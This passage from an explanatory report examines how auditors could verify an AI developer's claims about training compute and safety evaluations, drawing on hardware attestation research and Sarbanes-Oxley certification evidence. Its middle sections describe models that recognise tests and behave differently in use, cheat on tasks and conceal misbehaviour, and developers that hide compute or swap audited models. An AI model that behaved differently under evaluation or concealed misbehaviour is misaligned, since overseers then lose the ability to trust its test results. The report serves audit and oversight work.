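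Heron is much harder to check. The largest model in the experiments had one billion parameters, and Heron's pretraining took about 11 million times as many operations as the GPT-2 run. The memory effect grew stronger with model size, which is encouraging, but it seemed to weaken towards the end of training. The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces its training data during training and nobody can fix the order in advance. That excludes most of the last 1.9 × 10^25 operations in Claim A, which make up a fifth of the total.

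The method also gives the auditor the developer's training data, code and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. They do not claim that their tests catch every forgery, since a determined developer might combine several tricks or misreport its settings. Baker and colleagues add that training code could secretly load prepared weights from a file disguised as data, so the auditor has to examine the code too.

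### Records signed by the chips

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can sign a record of the code and data it ran. With enough of them, an auditor would not have to rely on logs that Tarnbrook's engineers can edit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how secure processors attached to the AI chips could combine their records into one signed statement that a model took fewer than a given number of operations. The developer would not have to reveal the exact number.

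In the version Baker and colleagues outline, each chip starts only with approved system software. When the developer loads a job, it declares whether the job is training and where the weights and data are. The software compares this declaration with what the chip does and signs a certificate with a secret key. A protected counter records how many certificates the chip has issued, so the developer cannot discard one unnoticed.

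The auditor has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the secrecy of the key. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false certificates. This is a serious weakness because developers own their chips and can take them apart. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts keys from recent Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. It also undermined the guarantees of Nvidia's AI chips, which rely on those processors.

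A developer could also connect ordinary chips to protected ones and do part of the work where no certificate recorded it. Or it could hide the real weights in output that looked harmless. A genuine signature shows only that a particular chip ran a particular job, so the auditor still needs an inventory of all the chips.

Developers had released a limited version of such certificates as open-source software by 2023, but certifying a training run of Heron's size is harder. In April 2025 the protected mode on AI chips did not yet support jobs that used several chips, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. In January 2026 Nvidia announced racks that would extend protection to 72 chips working together, but Heron needed 20,000. Baker and colleagues expect the chips' security flaws to be hard to fix without replacing the chips.

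### Accounting for the whole cluster

Compute accounting compares the declared jobs with everything the cluster could have done, to see whether the unexplained time is too short for a hidden run. This is how an auditor could account for Tarnbrook's own cluster between 1 June 2026 and 28 February 2027:

| Use of the 20,000 chips | Days |
|---|---|
| Abandoned attempt | 21 |
| Main stage of Heron's pretraining | 90 |
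| Heron's reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 72 |
| Smaller experiments | 41 |
| Evaluations and serving older models | 28 |
| Maintenance and faults | 15 |
| Unexplained | 6 |
| Total | 273 |

At 50 per cent utilisation, six days would allow 0.5 × 10^25 operations. Even if Tarnbrook had used all of those operations on Heron, and the reported count was also 5 per cent too low, the total would still be just under 10^26.

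However, the auditor should be suspicious of the 72 days, because a developer can hide an undeclared job by claiming that a declared one ran more slowly than it did. Generating text usually uses hardware much less efficiently than training does, and Tarnbrook reports that Heron generated its 10 trillion tokens at 10 per cent utilisation, which took 59 of those days. At 40 per cent, the same work would have taken 15 days and left 44 free, enough for another 3.0 × 10^25 operations.

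Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. One of their solutions is to assume every declared job ran efficiently and treat the remaining time as unexplained. That would catch the trick, but it would also fail an honest developer with slow software. Tarnbrook's auditor could instead have the cluster repeat a random sample of the writing and measure its speed. The auditor should also look for duplicate jobs and for code that performs useless calculations to fill time.

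A developer that expected this check might tamper with the chips' performance counters, so for rival governments Baker and colleagues propose separate, tamper-evident sensors that record each chip's power use. Inferring a chip's work from its power use alone is still an unsolved problem. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the sensors are unnecessary if the verifier trusts the counters. A commercial auditor that trusts the counters could therefore do a simple version of compute accounting today, using them along with logs and bills.

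The versions designed to withstand determined cheating are much less mature. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that most of the approaches it covered needed years of research, although physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues concluded in mid-2025 that a state could probably still evade the technical approaches. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed hardware checks in AAL-4, their most distant level.

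### The missing public estimates

Outside researchers have provided another check on compute claims for older models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates training compute from published model sizes, token counts and hardware, as anyone can for Llama 3.1. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 generally do not publish these figures, and there seem to be no reliable public estimates to compare with their claims. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to notice if an auditor makes a mistake about one of these models.

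Tarnbrook could restore part of this check by publishing the number of Heron's active parameters and training tokens. Anyone could then repeat the multiplication. Competitors would also learn something about the design, which is probably why few companies publish these figures. Tarnbrook would reveal less by giving them only to a regulator.

### What the officer and the auditor can sign

On this evidence, the chief technology officer can certify the count itself and describe her search for anything missing:

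> Heron's training took 9.0 × 10^25 operations, plus or minus 5 per cent, excluding repeated calculations. The annex gives separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, the abandoned attempt, and generating text with Osprey. The work took place on the two clusters listed there. After searching our payments, leases and cloud accounts, I know of no other computing that contributed to Heron.

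The auditor can honestly offer reasonable assurance on the count if they have counted the parameters, tested the token logs, confirmed the rented chip-hours with the provider and re-run a sample of the training. The report could read:

> In our opinion, the count for Heron is fairly stated in all material respects. We re-ran 22 randomly chosen intervals of the main pretraining stage and traced the starting weights to a recorded random seed. We could not account for 6 of 273 days on Tarnbrook's own cluster. We give no opinion on whether Tarnbrook trained other models on computers outside the two listed clusters.

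If Tarnbrook kept only scheduler logs and a final weights file, the auditor could still count the parameters and confirm the chip-hours. But the auditor would have to rely on Tarnbrook's own statement of the token count, and utilisation could be between 30 and 50 per cent. This evidence might be enough for a model far below the threshold, but for Heron the auditor should disclaim a conclusion.

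## Checking claims about safety evaluations

In Claim B, Tarnbrook states that it tested the released version of Heron with all 14 evaluations in its safety framework and reported every result. This combines several assertions that need different evidence, so no single calculation can check it. Most readers will also assume that the evaluations were good enough to reveal a dangerous capability. Tarnbrook's rewritten claim doesn't say this, but the auditor still needs to assess it, because a result from a test that could not have revealed such a capability is little evidence of safety.

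### Five assertions in Claim B

| Assertion | Main test | Are records enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Each evaluation took place | Compare the test log with the job scheduler and the saved answers | Usually |
| The results are accurate | Re-mark the saved answers and re-run a sample | For the marking, but a re-run needs the model |
| The annex omits nothing | Compare it with the framework's list and a log of every run | Yes, if staff cannot edit the log |
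| The tested model is the released one | Compare fingerprints of the two sets of weights | Yes, if somebody recalculates them from the files |
| The methods were strong enough to reveal the capability | Experts examine the methods and try to get a higher score | No, and even with the model this is a judgement |

A developer could fake an evaluation of Heron by copying an older model's answers into the log, but the job scheduler would show no matching job. As another check, an employee could feed the saved answers back through Heron, while the auditor watches, to measure how likely Heron was to write them. This is quicker than generating new answers and should expose text from a very different model, though perhaps not from an earlier version of Heron.

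Accuracy matters most near a threshold. Suppose Heron got 48 of 200 questions right in the biological weapons evaluation, or 24 per cent, and Tarnbrook's framework requires extra safeguards at 25 per cent. Two correct answers marked wrong would be a material error, so the auditor should re-mark all 200 instead of a sample. Re-running the evaluation is a less exact check because a model's answers vary from run to run. Chance could move a score on 200 questions by up to about six percentage points either way, so a second result of 28 per cent would not prove that Tarnbrook had misreported the first. But it would suggest that one run is not enough to tell which side of the threshold Heron is on.

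To check for omissions, the auditor compares the annex with the framework, which is easy for Tarnbrook because its framework names 14 evaluations. Real frameworks are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18 per cent and the best was 34 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard for an auditor to determine whether they have kept their commitments or omitted a required evaluation.

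A developer can also leave out bad results by choosing which version of a model to report. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one leading laboratory tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and then published the top scorer. Checking that score might not have revealed the omission, because the score itself could have been accurate. Tarnbrook's log should therefore cover the versions it decided not to release.

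Matching fingerprints show that two files of weights are identical, but customers use more than the weights. Tarnbrook might serve a compressed copy of Heron to save money, or change its standing instructions, content filters or tools. Outsiders would struggle to notice such changes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that attacking a model with test prompts cannot verify that a company is serving the expected version. The auditor should have somebody recalculate fingerprints on a few machines that serve customers, and the annex should list the instructions, filters and tools in use during each test.

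Judging whether the evaluation methods were strong enough takes specialists with access to the model. They would try better prompts, more attempts and extra tools to see whether the score rises. They also need a version without guardrails, such as the one METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities.

Evaluators rarely get the time this work needs. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release and reduced the scope of its work. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A low score after four days is weaker evidence of safety than the same score after 20, even if both are accurate.

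### Scoring rules and faulty tests

The scoring rule can affect a result as much as the model does, as METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon showed. Even under a single rule, the margin of error was wide:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
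| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given, because the estimate is far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

If a framework required extra safeguards at 50 hours, whether they applied would depend on how cheating was counted. Discarding the doubtful attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

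METR normally counts cheating as failure, and an auditor could confirm the 11.3-hour figure under that rule. The figure would still be a poor guide to what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. An auditor checking that conclusion would have to start with OpenAI's scores.

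A developer can apply a clear scoring rule correctly and still get a misleading score if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024. Software engineers chose them from 1,699 candidates, and three experts reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests rejected working programs for not using a function name the problem never mentioned. Others checked for features the problem had not asked for.

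Those flawed problems number about 82, or 16 per cent of the full 500. Even a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would therefore struggle to score much above 84 per cent. The best models at the time scored about 81 per cent, but they had seen some of the answers. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or details of the problem for certain tasks. The faulty tests lowered scores and the leaked answers raised them, so nobody could tell from a score how well a model could program. An auditor who re-ran the benchmark would have got much the same score and could truthfully have called the reported score accurate.

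OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Experts had twice approved a faulty test of ordinary programming, where anyone can run a program to see whether it works. Experts on biological weapons cannot check a test's answers by building the weapon, so their approval presumably deserves less confidence.

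Faults in a safety evaluation are more dangerous when they understate a model's capabilities than when they overstate them. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting auditors define their own measures instead of only validating the ones a company has chosen. This would help because a company has little reason to look for faults in a test when its model's failure on that test suggests the model is safe.

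### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose one of Tarnbrook's evaluations sends Heron 300 requests for help with a biological weapon, and Heron refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, that chance is:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

A model that fails once in every 100 requests would pass this test about 5 per cent of the time. If a model passes, the auditor can rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. If attackers made 10,000 such requests a day, about 100 would succeed at a 1 per cent failure rate.

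To rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence, Tarnbrook would need this many trials without a failure:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000

If people took two minutes to judge each answer, they would need 10,000 hours. Another model could judge the answers much faster, but it would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000, people would still have to examine about 300 false alarms. A single real failure would raise the number of trials required to about 474,000.

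These figures assume that the trials are independent and that the test requests are a random sample of the requests Heron will receive. Neither assumption is likely to be true. Test writers often produce many versions of the same idea. If the 300 requests were 10 scenarios with 30 wordings each, and Heron always treated the wordings of a scenario alike, the test would contain only 10 independent trials. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

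Attackers look for requests that work rather than choosing them at random, and they can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer attempts, and can then publish the successful prompt for others to copy. One weakness that a test missed could therefore cause thousands of failures in a week.

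More trials of the same kind would not fix any of this. The 1 per cent limit applies only to requests like the 300 tested. The auditor can confirm that Heron refused all 300 and can publish the requests, or describe them if they are too dangerous to publish.

### Models that behave differently in tests

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Engineers can deliberately build a system that doesn't, as Volkswagen did to pass emissions tests. A language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

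There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that leading models, when asked, could distinguish records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity and found them in about 26 per cent of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations.

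The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites a 2026 study of open-weight reasoning models in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers. In a 2025 experiment, the size and direction of the effect varied from model to model. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction and would have to measure the effect for each model and kind of behaviour.

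Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in conditions like real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests and passes because the limit is 10 per cent. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 per cent, which is above the limit.

An average score cannot reveal how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and use. Suppose one model always shows a behaviour in tests and never in use, while another shows it half the time in both. Averaged equally over the two settings, both score 50 per cent, and repeating the measurement would not distinguish them. An auditor therefore has to measure each setting separately and compare the results.

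How much this matters depends on the claim, as some examples for Heron show:

| Claim | Effect if Heron behaves differently in tests |
|---|---|
| "Heron can find this type of security flaw." | The claim survives, because Heron has done it |
| "Heron refuses 98 per cent of dangerous requests from users." | The test result is weaker evidence for the rate in use |
| "Heron deceives users in less than 10 per cent of conversations." | The claim could be false even though Heron passed the test |

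Vishwarupe and colleagues propose TRACE, an audit procedure that repeats test tasks in settings that resemble real use and removes possible clues one at a time to see which ones affect the behaviour. TRACE produces a narrower claim instead of a new score, and the audit report must give the model version, instructions, tools, sampling settings and excluded cases. The procedure's main weakness is that a model might detect clues that people miss. Some tests, such as an invented scenario designed to elicit sabotage, may have no realistic equivalent to compare with.

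Claim B does not depend on solving this problem, because Tarnbrook reports only how Heron behaved in the tests.

### Whether behavioural tests can verify safety

Seth and Sankarapu argue that even well-run tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, mainly because the model may behave differently in tests. They found that many of the 21 laws, codes and other instruments they examined presume evidence about properties such as hidden objectives. They call a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when no independent party can repeat the check or when the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim.

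The argument that passing safety tests is no evidence against a hidden objective is sound if a model can hides its objective perfectly. If there was a 2 per cent chance of a hidden objective before the tests, and a model with one would always pass, the chance is still 2 per cent after a pass. But if the tests would catch half of such models, a pass lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. The dispute is therefore largely about how well models can hide their objectives.

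METR has some evidence that AI models do not yet hide misbehaviour very well. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and METR took OpenAI's detection of this as a sign that the company would also catch something worse. But METR says it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to evade detection. Testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to determine before release whether it had.

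Seth and Sankarapu's argument is weaker on what governance requires. For example, a developer can comply with California's SB 53 without proving that its model has no hidden objective. They accept that a developer may satisfy the law with documents alone, and ask only whether an outsider could verify the underlying safety claim. They checked four of the 21 instruments against the legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their argument is more convincing as a warning against treating a passed test as proof of safety than as a description of the law.

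Supporters of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) reply that regulators of aircraft and medical devices also accept evidence that only puts an upper limit on the probability of failure. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know much more about how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. Their answer seems right for now, because Heron's users can ask it anything.

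Another reply is that a company can limit the harm a model could do, whatever the model's objectives, for example by restricting what it can access and monitoring its actions. This is probably the most useful reply, since the public cares more about harm than about a model's motives. But somebody would still have to test those restrictions against a model trying to defeat them. Seth and Sankarapu also note that evidence about restrictions doesn't show whether the model has a hidden objective.

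They propose checking claims by examining the model's internal workings. In a pilot, a developer might claim that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer would support the claim with a probe of the model's internal activity, an experiment that disables parts of the model to find which ones the refusal depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would try to reproduce all three results and publish the outcome, even if the attempt failed.

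Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their proposal to be that such evidence could be as fragile as behavioural tests. A probe might work reliably without measuring what makes the model safe. They hope agreement between three methods would reduce this risk, and say governance should require narrower claims if the pilot fails. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise warns that findings about a model's internals do not certify its overall safety.

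The pilot would also cover only claims that a verifier can check on a prepared set of cases, so a developer could not use it to support the hardest claim, that a model has no hidden objective of any kind. For now, the simpler parts are feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, while Heron uses 500 billion parameters for each token.

### Running evaluations in protected hardware

Hardware cannot make a weak test stronger, but it could replace Tarnbrook's unreliable log. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run an evaluation in a trusted execution environment without revealing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the developer:

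1. The environment starts up with published software and signs a record of what it is running.
2. The developer and the auditor check that record. The developer then uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and scoring code.
3. The environment runs the test and signs the result together with fingerprints of the weights, questions and code. This record goes into a public log.
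4. When a customer later uses the model in such an environment, it checks that the weights match the audited fingerprint. The customer receives a signed record with each answer.

The customer's check is valuable because it would show whether the company had replaced the model after the audit.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and used it to run a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They had to compress the model because memory was limited. The compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version on an ordinary AI chip. On another benchmark, the two versions gave toxic answers in 2.4 and 2.6 per cent of cases.

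The system can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, which lets a developer audit one and release the other. The seven-point gap in accuracy is a reason for caution about doing so, although the two tests also differed in other settings. If Tarnbrook tested a compressed copy of Heron and released the uncompressed model, Claim B would be false even if the hardware's signature were valid.

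The protected version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as running the model on the AI chip. Most of the difference came from using general-purpose processors; the protection itself roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of perhaps five times with AI chips that support protection.

By November 2026, Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, had tried a similar system on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran the model on a protected Nvidia chip and tested it with secret questions that no model had ever processed. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Secrecy matters because test data often leaks. Earlier research that Trask and colleagues cite found strong evidence of leaks for about half of 31 models.

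AVERI still had to trust Google, which kept secret some of the code that ran the model and operated the service that signed and verified the hardware's record. AVERI knew about the secret code and accepted the arrangement. The pilot used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Heron would need at least 500 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter.

Most evaluators cannot use such a system yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered Nvidia's protected mode through their interfaces. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the technology needs more research before regulators could rely on it to confirm that a particular evaluation ran and produced a particular result. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed their work more than the computing did, which suggests that standard contracts would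 also help.

A mature version would let the auditor confirm that an evaluation took place, that the result is accurate and that the tested weights are the released ones. It would not reveal runs that Tarnbrook carried out elsewhere and left out of the annex, and it would still sign the result of a bad test.

### What can be signed for Claim B

The chief technology officer can certify Claim B if the storage records confirm all 14 fingerprints and she has good evidence that nobody could delete a run from the log. The annex should also give the scoring rules and the instructions, tools and filters in use, and she should add a sentence about the claim's limits:

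> These results describe Heron's behaviour in the tests, and I do not certify that it behaves the same way in use.

The auditor can offer reasonable assurance on the same facts. The strength of the methods remains a matter of judgement, but the auditor can describe how hard the specialists tried to get a worse result:

> In our opinion, Claim B is fairly stated in all material respects. We watched Tarnbrook recalculate the fingerprints for all 14 evaluations. We regraded every answer in the three evaluations with results closest to a threshold, and ran each of those evaluations ten more times. Our specialists had access to a version of Heron without guardrails for 20 working days and found no method that took a result over its threshold. We give no opinion on whether other methods would do so.

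An insurer could compare the 20 days with SecureBio's four and decide how much weight to give the result. Without access to the model, the auditor could not do the re-runs or the specialists' search.

Neither signer can derive Claim C from these results, and it remains the opinion of most of Tarnbrook's risk committee. The evaluations provide evidence only about how often Heron helps people who are trying to cause a catastrophe, and only for the requests that Tarnbrook thought of. The committee has to estimate how many people will try, whether Heron's help will make the difference, and whether anyone will stop them in time.

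## What certification and audit changed in finance and pollution control

No law yet requires an AI company's officer to certify claims like Tarnbrook's, so nobody has measured what certification would change. Economists have measured the effect of similar certifications on company accounts and factory pollution. Chief executives' sworn statements moved share prices little or not at all, and an extra audit of companies' controls had clear costs and disputed benefits. The clearest improvement came from an experiment in India that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

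### Sworn statements and share prices

In June 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or explain under oath why they could not. The deadline for 688 of the companies was 14 August. If investors learned something from an oath, the company's shares should have risen more that day than the whole market's movement would predict.

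Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no such gain among the 688 companies, and no fall at those that failed to sign. Florida State University (2007) quotes Haslem's explanation: "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad." More than 95 per cent of the companies signed on time. The rest were bankrupt or had well-publicised accounting problems, so investors learned little from their failure to sign.

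*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle 2005, published in a journal in 2006) did find a gain in share prices. It covers 40 banking groups, all of which signed certifications. On the day a bank signed, its shares rose by an average of only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent more than expected, which could be chance. But the first two banks to sign, on 31 July, gained more than 2 per cent, and the banks that had not yet signed also rose that day. Hirtle thinks investors saw the first two signatures and expected the other banks to follow. Adding each bank's gain on 31 July to its gain on its own signing day gives a total of 0.85 to 1 per cent. The next 25 banks by size, which the order did not cover, had no significant gain on those days.

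This addition partly explains why the two studies differ. Bhattacharya and colleagues looked for a reaction around the date each company signed, and Hirtle's banks had no significant gain by that measure either.

Hirtle's explanation is that outsiders find banks unusually hard to assess. Many bank loans go to borrowers that outsiders know little about, and banks can change their trading positions within days. The gains were larger at banks with more of these assets, and at banks whose credit ratings the agencies disagreed about. However, the Federal Reserve already spot-checked banks' accounts, which should have made them more credible than other companies' even before anyone swore to them. The sample is also small, and much of the result depends on what happened on 31 July. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found gains on average for companies that certified under the same order,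 so findings differ even for this one event.

If Hirtle is right, an officer's certificate is most informative at companies that outsiders cannot see into, such as AI developers. But a share price only reflects what investors believe. HealthSouth, which ran rehabilitation hospitals, also swore to its accounts in August 2002, and they later proved to be part of a fraud of about $2.7 billion that investors had not detected.

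A signature is also more informative when some companies refuse to give it. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that chose to certify their accounts were less likely to inflate their earnings. This may be because honest companies had less to fear from signing, rather than because signing made them honest. Tarnbrook could get the same benefit by signing its certificate for Heron before any law required it, especially if a competitor had declined to sign the same wording. Once every developer has to sign, the certificate no longer distinguishes confident companies from the rest, and its value depends on what the officers do before signing and what happens to them if they are wrong.

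### Signing at the top of the form

None of these studies measured whether signing makes the signer more honest. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) seemed to show that it could, if people signed a form before filling it in instead of afterwards. The paper reported two laboratory experiments and a field test with a car insurer. The insurer asked 13,488 customers for their current mileage, which they had a reason to understate because lower mileage could mean a lower premium. Those who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 10 per cent more than those who signed at the bottom. Moving the signature appeared to be an inexpensive way to make people more honest, and some government agencies adopted it.

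The same researchers and two others tried to reproduce the effect. *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (2020), by Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, reports five variations on the experiment with 4,559 participants and an exact repeat of one laboratory experiment with 1,235. None showed an effect. The researchers also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had average odometer readings about 15,000 miles apart before the field test began, which is very unlikely if the insurer had assigned them at random.

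They published the original insurance data with their paper. In August 2021 three behavioural scientists who check published research on their blog, Data Colada, used the data to show that somebody had fabricated the field test. The customers' reported driving was spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, with nothing above that, whereas real drivers cluster around a typical distance. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the next month.

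The failed replication tested where people sign, so it does not show that signatures are useless. But Tarnbrook should not expect its chief technology officer to be more careful because a solemn statement comes at the start of her certificate. The account of her inquiry, which opens the certificate, would be just as useful at the end.

The paper had five authors and had passed peer review, and its summary figures looked fine for nine years. Outsiders found the fabrication within about a year of getting the individual records. An annex that gives every answer Heron produced in an evaluation would let outsiders look for similar signs of fabrication, although Tarnbrook would have to withhold the answers on biological weapons.

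### HealthSouth and the threat of prison

HealthSouth's chief executive, Richard Scrushy, was the first to stand trial on charges of falsely certifying accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud and testified at his trial, and one had secretly recorded him for the FBI. Scrushy's lawyers argued that the five had deceived him and were now accusing him in return for lighter sentences. In June 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him on all 36 counts.

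Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, had pleaded guilty to falsely certifying the accounts and received 27 months in prison under the new law. Scrushy, the more senior signer, denied knowing anything and was not imprisoned under that law. In a 2009 civil case, where the shareholders only had to show that their account was more likely than not to be true, a judge found that Scrushy had known about the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

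Prosecutors have rarely used section 906, the Act's criminal provision, since then. When they do, they usually add it to ordinary fraud charges, which require much the same proof of what the officer knew. The SEC has used the section 302 certificate more often, in civil cases that mostly included other charges too. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court confirmed that the SEC can sue an officer for certifying a false report, and that it can recover an officer's bonus after a restatement even if someone else committed the misconduct. The SEC had already used the bonus rule against Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing him of any wrongdoing. He agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million.

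This record is a reason to prefer penalties that do not require proof of what an officer knew, such as the repayment clause in the certificate for Heron. It probably understates the deterrent effect of section 906, because nobody can count the officers who refused to sign a false report and had it corrected instead. But criminal penalties would be even harder to use against an AI developer. HealthSouth's staff had invented the figures and could describe how they did it. If a fault in Tarnbrook's logging software makes Claim B false, there are no conspirators to testify, and a jury might never hear from anyone who knew the claim was false.

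### The extra audit of controls

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to their assessment. Companies whose publicly held shares are worth less than $75 million are exempt from section 404(b). Companies just below this threshold are much like those just above it, so researchers can compare the two groups to see what the attestation changes.

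Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, studied the rule's first years, when small companies could delay complying. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated what exempt companies saved and lost. Their sample had 5,302 companies, according to freewritings.law (2018). McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues describe a longer comparison around the $75 million threshold on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined audit fees and a sample of restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published) in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025).

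| Study | Companies | Cost of attestation | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iliev | US companies above and below the $75 million line in the early years | Small companies lost market value on balance | More conservative earnings |
| Ge and colleagues | Exempt companies, 2007–2014 | $388 million, which exempt companies saved in audit fees | Exempt companies lost $719 million in operating performance by not fixing weaknesses, and their concealment delayed a $935 million fall in market value |
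| McCallen and colleagues | Companies with $25 million to $125 million of public shares, 2004–2015 | Audit fees 50 per cent higher and overheads 25 per cent higher | No improvement found |
| GAO | 96 companies for fees, 2019–2023; 100 restatements, 2022–2023 | Median rise of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in audit fees on losing the exemption | Among restating companies, 73 per cent of exempt ones and 59 per cent of the others reported ineffective controls |

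Iliev's comparison of American companies cannot isolate the effect of the audit, because small companies could at first delay the managers' assessment as well as the audit. Some of the costs and caution in reported earnings may have come from managers examining their own controls for the first time.

Ge and colleagues make the strongest case for the auditor. The $719 million loss alone is almost twice the savings in fees. Their other loss, from a delayed fall in share prices, should not be added to it, because such a delay mostly moves money from people who bought too early to people who sold in time. The main uncertainty is that nobody can directly observe an undisclosed weakness, so these figures rest on an estimate of which companies had one.

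McCallen and colleagues found no sign that auditor attestation led to fewer restatements or more reliable earnings. Companies subject to it disclosed control weaknesses slightly less often than exempt companies. It is hard to attribute this to companies fixing their weaknesses, because that should have made their accounts more reliable, and the study found no difference in reliability. Comparing similar companies is a good way to isolate the effect of the rule, but it provides little evidence about much smaller companies, and a count of restatements includes only the errors that somebody found.

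The GAO figures are weak evidence for either side. The gap between 73 and 59 per cent is based on 56 exempt companies and 44 others, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in seven if the two groups were the same. GAO warns that its samples do not represent all companies. It also cites its 2013 study, in which exempt companies restated their accounts more often than non-exempt ones.

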